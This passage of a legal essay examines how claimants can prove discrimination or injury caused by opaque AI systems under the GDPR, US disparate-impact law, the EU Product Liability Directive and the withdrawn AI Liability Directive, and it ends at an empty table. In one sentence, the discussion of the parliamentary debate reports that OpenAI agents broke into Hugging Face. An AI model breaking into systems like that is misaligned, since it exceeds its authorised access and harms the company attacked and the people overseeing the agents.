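The score in *Deliveroo* was built from two attendance statistics and was not hard to explain, although the case is sometimes presented as a victory over a black box. The company withheld the details and lost. The case therefore gives little guidance on a defendant who tells the court everything it knows about a model and still cannot explain the result.

### The explanation owed to a rejected customer

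In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice considered what a person can learn before going to court. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that rating. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

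The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

An agency can give that last sort of explanation even for an inherently opaque model, by rerunning it with one input changed. If changing a candidate's age from 55 to 35 turned a rejection into an interview, the candidate would have strong evidence of age discrimination. But a model can also pick up age from a graduation date or a long work history, and then changing only the stated age might make no difference.

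Dun & Bradstreet argued that the information was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or competent court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

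This puts CK in a better position than Meister, who had no right to learn why she had been rejected. But the GDPR right does not shift the burden of proof, and it covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court extended that category to a credit score that a lender relies on heavily. The explanation also concerns the customer's own data and does not show how often the system rejects women or older people, so it would not give her the comparison that the claimants used in *Danfoss*.

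### Disparate impact in the United States

American law has a similar way of challenging a practice without proving why someone adopted it. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a disparate-impact claim about hiring proceeds in three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes worse outcomes for a protected group, such as women or Black applicants.
2. The employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
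3. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have had less of this effect.

In 1989, the same year as *Danfoss*, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* that the second step shifted only the burden of production to the employer. Congress reversed that by statute in 1991 and gave the employer the burden of persuasion as well. The same statute also addresses opacity by letting an applicant challenge a decision process as a whole after showing that its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis." Much as in *Danfoss*, the applicant still has to show a disparity, but not which part of the process caused it.

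Age discrimination claims fall under a different statute. The employer can defend itself by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier than proving business necessity, but the employer still bears the burden of persuasion.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing these rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints against employers, then told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The order did not repeal the statutes, and individuals can still sue, but without the help of an agency that could have used its own powers to obtain the employer's data.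 That help matters most when the data are the only way to see what a system does.

### Mobley v. Workday and a presumption of malfunction

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software.

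In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead. She reasoned that employers may have delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday, which would make it their agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software put anyone at a disadvantage. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

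To win at trial under the existing rules, Mobley needs figures showing that the tools reject older applicants disproportionately. Workday and its customers have the data, so he depends on disclosure and on a statistician who can interpret the results.

In 2025 Janine Hiller and Destynie Sewell proposed instead that courts presume an advanced AI system malfunctioned if it is opaque and makes consequential decisions about people. Decisions about jobs are clearly consequential, so Mobley would mainly have to show that the screening tools were advanced and opaque. Workday would then have to prove that they worked properly.

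Whether the presumption would help Mobley with a claim of age discrimination depends largely on what counts as a malfunction. A tool trained on the past choices of an employer who mostly hired people in their twenties might predict that employer's preferences very accurately, and reject older applicants for that reason, while doing just what its designers intended. A tool that misread any CV set out in two columns would plainly be malfunctioning, but it would affect applicants of all ages. To help Mobley, the presumption would have to cover the first tool, and he would still need something to connect the presumed malfunction to his age.

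### Dropping the disparity

A presumption based on opacity and the importance of the decision would go further than *Danfoss*, which required a pay gap as well as an opaque system, and *Deliveroo*, where the unions had shown how the rule disadvantaged strikers. It would also go further than Article 18(2) of the Pay Transparency Directive, which applies only when the employer has broken a duty, because using a model that nobody can interpret is not in itself a breach.

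The best reason for going further is that a disparity may be impossible to show. The Danish union's first claim failed because its sample was too small, and a company that hires ten people a year may never produce enough data. Employers often do not record applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities. Statistics are also of little use to a person harmed by an error that affected nobody else. Requiring proof of a disparity in these cases could leave people with a right they cannot enforce, which the Court was trying to avoid in *Danfoss*.

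But the pay gap in *Danfoss* was also the only evidence that anything was wrong. Suppose that 1,000 employers use opaque screening tools, and 200 of the tools disadvantage older applicants without good reason. If a court presumes a fault in every case and nobody can rebut it, the court will be wrong 800 times. Now suppose the court first requires a gap in the results, which 90% of the unfair tools and 10% of the others produce. The presumption then applies to 180 unfair tools and 80 fair ones, so it is correct about 69% of the time.

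Employers with fair tools could rebut a presumption, but opacity makes that harder than in an ordinary discrimination case. Beale thinks employers who complain of having to prove a negative are mostly being unfair, since they usually need only prove an innocent explanation, such as a male colleague's better performance. An employer relying on an opaque score may have no such explanation. Dawson argues in *Proving Discrimination* that once the burden has shifted under EU law, the employer probably has to show that discrimination played no part at all. An employer can show that a tool passes older and younger applicants at similar rates far more easily than it can show that age had no influence on a particular rejection.

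This points to a weakness in the case for dropping the disparity requirement. Anyone with a tool's results can count how many older and younger applicants it rejects without understanding how it works, so inherent opacity does not hide a disparity. When a claimant cannot make this count, it is usually because somebody else has the results or never collected them. Disclosure deals with the first problem, and a rule like Article 18(2) could deal with the second by shifting the burden onto an organisation that failed in its duty to measure its results. Small numbers are also less of a problem when many employers use the same product, since a developer such as Workday may be able to combine their results.

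The reasoning in *Danfoss* could also help the triage patient. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in both services and employment, and the same burden-of-proof rule applies to each. Suppose the hospital's records show that its model misses 45 of every 1,000 heart attacks among women and 30 of every 1,000 among men. The patient could use that gap to make the hospital justify its use of the model, without having to explain how the model reached her own rating. Compensation for her heart attack would be harder to obtain, since a model that did as well for women as for men would still have missed 30 of those 45.

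## The EU Product Liability Directive

In the EU, the patient may have a better chance of compensation for her heart attack if she sues the developer instead of the hospital. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly covers AI systems. A court can count the difficulty of understanding such a system in the claimant's favour, but only if she also has some evidence that the system was defective or that a defect injured her.

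The directive applies to products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", left products released on that day under neither directive, so the EU corrected it in May 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products, unless a substantial modification makes one legally a new product. A software update or an AI system's continuous learning can have that effect. Suppose the developer first released the triage model in early 2027.

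### Products, losses and defendants

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside a commercial activity.

Information is not a product, as the Court of Justice found under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026) concludes that the new directive also gives no claim if a chatbot's grossly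 wrong medical advice damages someone's health.

The triage model seems closer to a smoke alarm than to the newspaper, because it calculates a warning from one patient's measurements. Its score is also information in a sense, since it has no effect until the nurse reads it, but a smoke alarm also only informs people of a danger. Article 7 requires courts to take into account the failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", and the legislators' own example is a smoke alarm. The Court of Justice will eventually have to decide how to distinguish such products from mere information.

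People can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The patient can therefore recover the income she lost because of her injury. But pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or damaged property, does not trigger liability, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. Derek Mobley's complaint about hiring software would therefore fall outside the directive. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for the money the agent loses them.

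The patient can sue the developer. If the developer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can sue a company that handles its warehousing and dispatch. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

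A hospital that only buys and uses the model is not on this list, so she would have to sue it under national law. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with such claims. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over reviving such rules. The hospital does count as a manufacturer if it builds a model for its own use, puts its own name on one, or substantially modifies the developer's model without the developer's consent, perhaps by retraining it in a way that creates new risks.

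Under Article 13, a manufacturer stays fully liable to the injured person even when a third party's mistake contributed to the harm, so the hospital's mere carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the patient.

### Getting the developer's evidence

Article 9 lets the patient ask the court for the developer's evidence once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The directive does not define plausibility. Her medical records, the low rating and a cardiologist's opinion that her symptoms called for urgent care might be enough. The court must then require the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. She could reasonably ask for the model's test results on women with chest pain, but not for every document the developer has about the model.

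The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, add that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it already has. If the developer holds raw test results, a court could therefore order it to break those results down by age and sex, though it is less clear that the court could order a new test. The court can also require the developer to present evidence in an accessible and understandable way if the cost and effort are proportionate, which would help a claimant who cannot read technical files.

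A trade secret does not automatically block disclosure. The court weighs the developer's interest in secrecy against the patient's interest in a remedy, and it can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 review by the law firm Jones Day, reports doubts about whether the Dutch bill adequately protects confidential information.

The patient can use her right to evidence under Article 9 only after she has sued, so she may have to risk legal costs before she sees any. She can also use it only against the defendant. The hospital holds most of the records of what happened to other patients, so if she sues only the developer, she needs another rule of national law to get them.

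### The presumptions

Under Article 10, the claimant must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. In five situations, however, the court must presume part of her case unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

| Provision | What triggers it | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
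| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causal link |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Defect, causal link or both |

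**Non-disclosure.** If the developer ignores an order to produce its test results for women, the court must presume that the model was defective, and the patient does not have to show bad faith. In *Benavides*, the American judge refused to treat Autopilot as defective partly because she was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld the crash data on purpose. A court applying the European rule would not have to decide that question, but it is unclear whether the presumption would survive if the evidence turned up before trial, as it did in *Benavides*.

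This route fails if the developer discloses everything it has and none of it explains the rating. An explanation that never existed is not at the developer's disposal, so the developer has not failed to disclose it.

The patient can often prove from documents that a safety rule was broken, without knowing how the model works. For example, if a rule requires representative training data and the developer trained the model almost entirely on men, the records should show it. According to the recitals, a product also breaks a safety rule if it lacks the logging functions that EU or national law requires. A patient seeking compensation can therefore rely on a breach of the AI Act's logging duty, although the Act itself does not provide for this.

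Wagner points out that Articles 7 and 10 contradict each other. A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the law requires, so breaching a legal safety requirement would be enough to prove a defect. But under Article 10, a breach only raises a presumption of defect, which the developer can rebut by proving that the product was safe anyway. Wagner expects the Court of Justice to have to resolve this.

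The safety rules that matter most for AI are the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data, accuracy and human oversight. The EU postponed them in 2026, after the Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027. Until they apply, a claimant cannot use a breach of them to trigger the presumption.

The delay can have effects after it ends. The AI Act's requirements generally do not apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the requirements began, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply. A triage model released to private hospitals in early 2027 might therefore never have to meet the requirements, in which case a patient it injured in 2031 could not rely on them.

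Other parts of the Act are no substitute. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. These include a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which is not meant to prevent missed heart attacks. The patient may still be able to rely on the EU's medical device rules, which already apply to much diagnostic software. Someone injured by software that controls traffic lights may have fewer other safety rules to rely on.

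The Directive presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction causes the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. If a faulty update made the model rate every patient as low risk that night, this presumption would probably apply. A single low rating is less clearly a malfunction, since even a good triage model misses some heart attacks. The recitals describe cases where the defect is undisputed, but Jones Day notes that Sweden's draft law seems to allow the presumption even when the defendant disputes the malfunction.

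**Typical damage.** The three presumptions of a defect don't establish that the defect caused the patient's damage. Suppose she has established that the model is defective because it misses too many heart attacks among women. An untreated heart attack is the kind of damage one would expect from this defect, so the court should presume that the defect caused her damage. But under the recitals, courts should decide what damage is typical mainly from similar cases, and there may be none for a new type of model.

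She may also benefit from other people's lawsuits. When the public is entitled to expect especially high safety, the recitals allow a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recitals give life-sustaining medical devices as an example. A court might extend this to a triage model, since every hospital using the same version runs the same software.

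### Machine learning and excessive difficulty

Article 10(4) deals most directly with opacity. The recitals tell courts to consider how complex the technology is, and give machine learning as an example. They also mention causal links that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The patient has to argue that proof would be excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove the difficulty or explain which features of the model cause it.

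The developer can dispute that the claimant's case is difficult to prove. For instance, it might show that it has given her expert a working copy of the model and enough data to test her claim at a reasonable price. Better disclosure makes this argument stronger.

Even if the court accepts that proof is too difficult, the claimant must still show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, so opacity alone is not enough, as in *Danfoss*.

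Critics consider the provision circular. It exists for people who cannot prove a defect because the system is opaque, yet it requires them to show that a defect was likely, and the same opacity may prevent them from showing even that.

Article 10(4) mainly lowers the standard of proof. According to the recitals, national law often requires "a high degree of probability", which a merely likely defect or causal link would not meet. German judges must normally be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, whereas Irish judges ask only whether something is more likely than not. Evidence about how often a model fails can make a defect likely even if nobody knows why it fails.

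Suppose the developer's tests show that its model misses 100 of every 1,000 heart attacks among women with the patient's symptoms. Experts agree that a model as safe as the public is entitled to expect would miss only 30, all among those 100. The patient can prove a defect from these figures. Proving that the defect caused her low rating is harder, because the safer model would also have missed 30 of every 100 women this one missed. The chance that the defect caused her low rating is therefore 70%.

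If we set aside the presumption about typical damage and assume that prompt treatment would have prevented her injury, a German court would probably not accept 70% as ordinary proof of causation. Under Article 10(4), she would only need to show that the causal link was likely, so the court would presume it. In Ireland she could win with the same figures under the ordinary standard, so Article 10(4) adds little there if "likely" means more likely than not.

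If the model misses 45 of every 1,000 heart attacks among such women instead of 100, the chance that the defect affected the patient's rating is 15 in 45, or 33%, which is hard to describe as likely. She could still try to use the presumption for typical damage, because that depends on the kind of damage and not on the odds in her case. The developer would reply that two out of three such misses would have happened without the defect.

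Whether that reply succeeds depends on how strong a rebuttal has to be, which Article 10 does not specify. If the developer only has to show that the defect probably made no difference, 67% is enough. But German law normally requires a party to disprove a legal presumption to the full standard of proof, and 67% would fall well short. A German court might therefore have to award compensation for an injury that the defect probably did not cause.

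If someone has kept the patient's data and a copy of the model, the developer can correct the fault and run her data again instead of arguing about averages. If the corrected model still rates her as low risk, the defect probably made no difference to her. The developer does not need to explain the original rating to make this argument.

The circle remains when the failure is isolated. Suppose the developer has disclosed everything, the model misses no more heart attacks than people are entitled to expect, and nobody can explain why it rated this patient as low risk. She has no evidence that a defect is likely, so she loses. A presumption in her favour would make the developer liable for every missed heart attack it could not explain, including those the best available model would have missed. The legislators wanted to avoid that result, since the recitals give "avoiding a reversal of the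 burden of proof" as one of their aims.

The patient could cite another recital, under which a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A literal reading might make the developer liable for any unexpected harm. But Article 7 makes a product's ability to keep learning only one of many circumstances that a court considers, and when a model with a known error rate misses a heart attack, that is not unexpected behaviour in the same sense.

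### The development-risk defence

Even if the patient establishes a defect and a causal link, the developer can escape liability under Article 11(1)(e) by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence, usually called the development-risk defence, depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the relevant time, regardless of what the developer knew.

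The defence concerns whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so it does not protect a developer merely because nobody could have explained the model's rating. If the model misses too many heart attacks among women, anyone with enough test cases can discover this by counting, even if they have no idea why it happens. A developer that never ran the test cannot rely on its own ignorance. As researchers find better ways of studying models, the defence should become narrower, because the most advanced knowledge will include their methods.

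The defence fits better if a failure depends on a rare combination of circumstances. For example, the model might underrate only patients who take a particular drug and also have an unusual heart rhythm, and the available medical records might contain hardly any such people. The developer would still have to prove that no available method could have found the problem. But a model that fails only in such rare cases may provide all the safety that people are entitled to expect. If so, it is not defective and the developer does not need the defence.

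Wagner makes a similar point about products in general. Courts assess defects by the standards in place when the manufacturer released the product, so later advances in safety technology do not make it defective. The defence could therefore rarely apply, even in theory, and Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used it successfully.

He also notes that Germany's Federal Court of Justice does not allow the defence for manufacturing faults. The court took that position in 1995, in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle. The maker might not have been able to spot the flaw in that bottle, but the danger of flawed bottles was well known. A developer who argues that nobody could have predicted one rating is in a similar position, because triage models are known to make mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because a fault in a model's design affects every copy,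 and German courts allow the defence for design faults.

The defence is weaker for software that the developer can still update. The law treats such software as still under the developer's control, and knowledge gained during that time also counts. Suppose nobody could have discovered the defect in 2027, but a study exposed it in 2028 and the patient had her heart attack in 2029. The developer probably could not rely on the state of knowledge in 2027. It also could not argue that an update introduced the defect after release, because Article 11(2) rules that out for software within its control.

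Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific types of product if these are proportionate and serve a public interest. In principle, a government could therefore abolish the defence for medical AI, after notifying the Commission and waiting up to six months for its opinion. Wagner thinks an exclusion for selected products would be hard to justify.

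Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, reports that Finland plans to continue without the defence. Hungary has limited it for medicines. The German bill kept it except for products of genetic engineering.

### National laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed one on 8 October 2026 and that the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

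Many other countries were behind schedule in the summer. In June, Faegre Drinker listed 13 that had made no significant public progress, including France and Spain. That month, Jones Day counted ten countries with published drafts, including Lithuania and Poland, which were both on Faegre Drinker's list.

The Swedish and Finnish drafts departed from the directive on the burden of proof by dropping the word "excessive" from Article 10(4), so a claimant would have to face only difficulties, rather than excessive difficulties, in proving her case. This would probably matter more for a moderately complicated machine than for an opaque AI system, where the difficulties are likely to be excessive anyway. The triage patient would still have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely.

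According to Jones Day, Sweden's draft requires disclosure of evidence before the court can apply the presumption for excessive difficulty. Jones Day calls Finland's approach similar, except that the claimant need not request evidence first, though doing so may strengthen her case. Jones Day also reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof, a result the recitals disclaim.

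German business groups also objected to the government's bill. The national association of chambers of commerce argued in a submission to the Bundestag that the bill's changes to the burden of proof went further than the directive required. Wagner thought the bill fully met Germany's obligation to implement the directive, and that it was too late to complain about the directive itself.

Article 3 forbids member states from adopting rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless the directive expressly allows them. Wagner recalls that the Court of Justice enforced such a limit when it rejected a French law extending the 1985 directive's liability rules to property used for business, because that directive did not authorise the extension. A developer sued in Sweden or Finland could use that precedent to argue that the court must read the word "excessive" back into the national law.

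In a country that misses the deadline, the patient could not rely directly on Article 10 against a private developer, because an EU directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. She would have to use existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

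## Fault claims against deployers who did not build the model

The Product Liability Directive gives the patient a claim against the developer, but she may still want to sue the hospital. The developer could be bankrupt, or its model could be as safe as people are entitled to expect while the hospital used it badly. Someone with a purely financial loss has even more reason to sue the deployer, because the directive does not cover such losses. If a bank refuses a customer a loan because its scoring model made an error, the customer will usually have to prove under national law that the bank was at fault.

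### When a user becomes a manufacturer

A hospital that rebrands or substantially modifies a model legally becomes its manufacturer. A court looks first to product safety law to decide whether a change is substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer did not foresee in its risk assessment. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk.

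Choosing a cut-off score from the range in the developer's manual would probably not meet this test, because the developer foresaw that choice. Retraining the model on data from the hospital's own patients might meet it. The hospital could still escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that its change did not affect. But retraining can alter every numerical setting in a neural network, so there may be no such part.

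Holding deployers liable as manufacturers when their retraining creates a new hazard could discourage useful retraining. Suppose a hospital's patients are much older than the people in the training data. Retraining might make the model safer for most of them, but if it also created a new hazard for a few, the hospital could be liable as a manufacturer. If the hospital kept using the unsuitable model unchanged, it would be liable only for negligence.

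National law sometimes makes negligence easier to prove. Section 630h of the German Civil Code presumes that a hospital made a mistake if a risk it could fully control injured the patient. German courts have applied this idea to faulty equipment. Opacity may help the hospital avoid the presumption, because the hospital can argue that it could not fully control a model that nobody understands.

### The Commission's 2022 proposal

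In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the *AI Liability Directive*, for claims based on fault. It would have left each country to define fault but would have changed how claimants proved parts of their case.

Article 3, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have let a person who suspected that a high-risk system had injured her ask the developer or the deployer for evidence. If it refused, she could have gone to court before suing anyone, and the court could have ordered disclosure if she showed that a claim for damages was plausible. Under the Product Liability Directive, she has to sue first. The recitals, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)496* (2022), would also have let courts order a company she was not suing to provide evidence if the defendant could not. The patient could therefore have seen both the hospital's and the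 developer's records before deciding which of them to sue.

If a defendant disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the court had to presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Refusing to disclose evidence before any court order did not trigger this presumption.

Article 4 dealt with causation. The court had to presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output if three conditions held:

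1. The claimant proved the fault, or the court presumed it because the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
2. It was "reasonably likely" that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant proved that the output had led to the damage.

The proposal set different conditions for developers and deployers, whom it called users. A developer of a high-risk system was at fault for this purpose if it broke one of several AI Act requirements, such as those on training data and accuracy. A claimant could show that a deployer was at fault by proving that it had not used or monitored the system according to the instructions, had not suspended it when it should have, or had fed it data irrelevant to its purpose. Breaches of other duties in EU or national law could also count.

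The recitals give the example of a system used outside its permitted area of operation. If a developer approved its triage model only for adults and a hospital used it on a 15-year-old, a court could readily accept that this lapse influenced the rating. Failing to file paperwork with a regulator would not qualify, because it is unlikely to have affected any rating.

### Presuming causation from fault

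The proposal would have helped the triage patient at the step where her claim is most likely to fail. In the earlier example, she lost because proper testing would have had only a 40% chance of preventing her injury. That might well count as "reasonably likely". If so, and if the missing test breached a duty of the right kind, the court would have presumed the causal link and left the hospital to disprove it. The recitals suggest that the hospital could rebut the presumption by showing that its fault "could not have caused the damage", and a 60% chance that the fault made no difference falls well short of showing that.

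But she would first have had to prove that the hospital was at fault. If it had followed every instruction, checked its results each month and trained its nurses, the presumption would not have applied, even if the model had given her a low rating that no one could explain. A 2024 version of the proposal, which the Council of the EU circulated, states that the claimant has to prove the defendant's fault under the applicable EU or national rules. It calls the presumption of causation the "least burdensome measure" that would give victims fair compensation.

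Opacity was relevant to the presumption of a causal link in two ways. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. The recitals mention opacity as one possible reason for that difficulty. For high-risk systems, the presumption applied without that finding, but the defendant could prevent it by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

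This exception would have benefited deployers that kept good records. If a hospital had saved the patient's inputs and could give her expert a working copy of the model, the ordinary rules of proof might have applied to her claim. Merely disclosing a million unreadable numerical settings would not have met the condition, because the evidence had to be sufficient to prove causation.

The triage patient might not have been able to use any of this. According to recital 15, the directive did not need to cover damage from a human assessment when the AI system "only provided information or advice". The Commission reasoned that the claimant could then trace the damage to a human act, as in a case without AI. That is true if the nurse examined the patient and formed an independent view, but much less convincing if the nurse sends home everyone with a low score.

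Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises this recital for weakening the proposal, but suggests a way round it. In *SCHUFA*, the lender's heavy reliance on a credit score was decisive. By analogy, a court could have reasoned that a rating caused the damage if it substantially shaped the nurse's assessment. The article also criticises the proposal for leaving "plausibility" vague and for not settling what care a deployer owes. The second omission is serious for a claimant who has to prove fault.

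### How the proposal ended

The Commission said in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". JD Vance, the US vice president, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog, American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the proposal was already in trouble.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave members of the European Parliament two other reasons that spring, according to Euronews (2025). She said that member states implement directives in different ways, and that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules. Her first reason supports a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, more than it supports having no law. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025),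 published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, had called for such a regulation in February.

Parliament was also divided. In May, its internal market committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). The commissioners confirmed the withdrawal in July, and the formal notice appeared on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal before the Court of Justice. Bertuzzi expected the legal affairs committee to decide on a challenge in early December (*EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week*, 2025). Its members declined by an overwhelming majority, according to MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*.

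### The argument over reviving it

The argument resumed in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Stanciuc reports that she wants a new act that also covers testing and development.

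Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. She accused the Greens and Socialists of demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance" from national governments. He pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive as laws that cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

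Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, makes the stronger argument about it. He told an interviewer that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed. Kokalari's point about competitiveness concerns developers, so it is weaker against a rule that would mainly help people sue a careless hospital or bank.

The phone charger comparison is a poor argument for the old proposal, though, because a charger's maker is liable without fault and the Product Liability Directive already treats the makers of AI systems the same way. The comparison works better for harm that occurs before a developer releases anything, which the directive does not cover. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

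The disagreement does not entirely follow party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive, proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, counts Voss among the MEPs who see gaps in the law.

When the Commission withdrew the proposal, it said it would assess whether to make a new one. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), a liberal group's account of a seminar on 10 November, still treats that assessment as unfinished. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told the seminar that a parent may see what a chatbot said to their child, but it is much harder to know how the company designed it to respond to a child in distress. He thinks those who made the choices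 should be able to explain how they tested for such risks. This resembles placing a burden of production on the developer for evidence about its own testing.

### Rules that presume fault

Some laws do the reverse of the European proposal, presuming fault and leaving the claimant to prove causation. Under Article 69 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, an organisation whose handling of personal information infringes someone's rights and causes damage must pay compensation unless it proves it was not at fault. The law applies to organisations that decide why and how to handle the information, which would normally include a bank that scores its customers with another company's model.

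The GDPR has a similar rule in Article 82. The claimant must prove a breach of the regulation, damage and a causal link. The organisation then escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event. In December 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted this as a presumption of fault. A deployer in the EU may therefore already have to prove that it took care, at least when it has mishandled someone's data.

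Neither rule depends on opacity, and neither covers AI accidents in general. A customer who lost a loan because a bank unlawfully used false information about her may well be covered. The triage patient's claim, however, is about medical care, and it would be hard to argue that every missed heart attack infringes a patient's data rights.

Brazil's AI bill comes closest to a burden that shifts because of opacity. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it then needed the approval of the Chamber of Deputies. Under the Senate's text, judges must reverse the burden of proof in the victim's favour if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or if the way the AI system works makes it excessively burdensome for the victim to prove what liability requires. Unlike the European proposal, this could cover fault as well as causation, and unlike Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive,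 it does not require a likely defect or causal link. A hospital that could show its own care might still escape a claim based on fault, but it would struggle to disprove causation if a judge also required that.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, takes a much smaller step. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault. The hospital could not use the autonomy defense, but the law would not help the patient show what the hospital should have done differently.

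| Rule | Status | What it does about proof |
|---|---|---|
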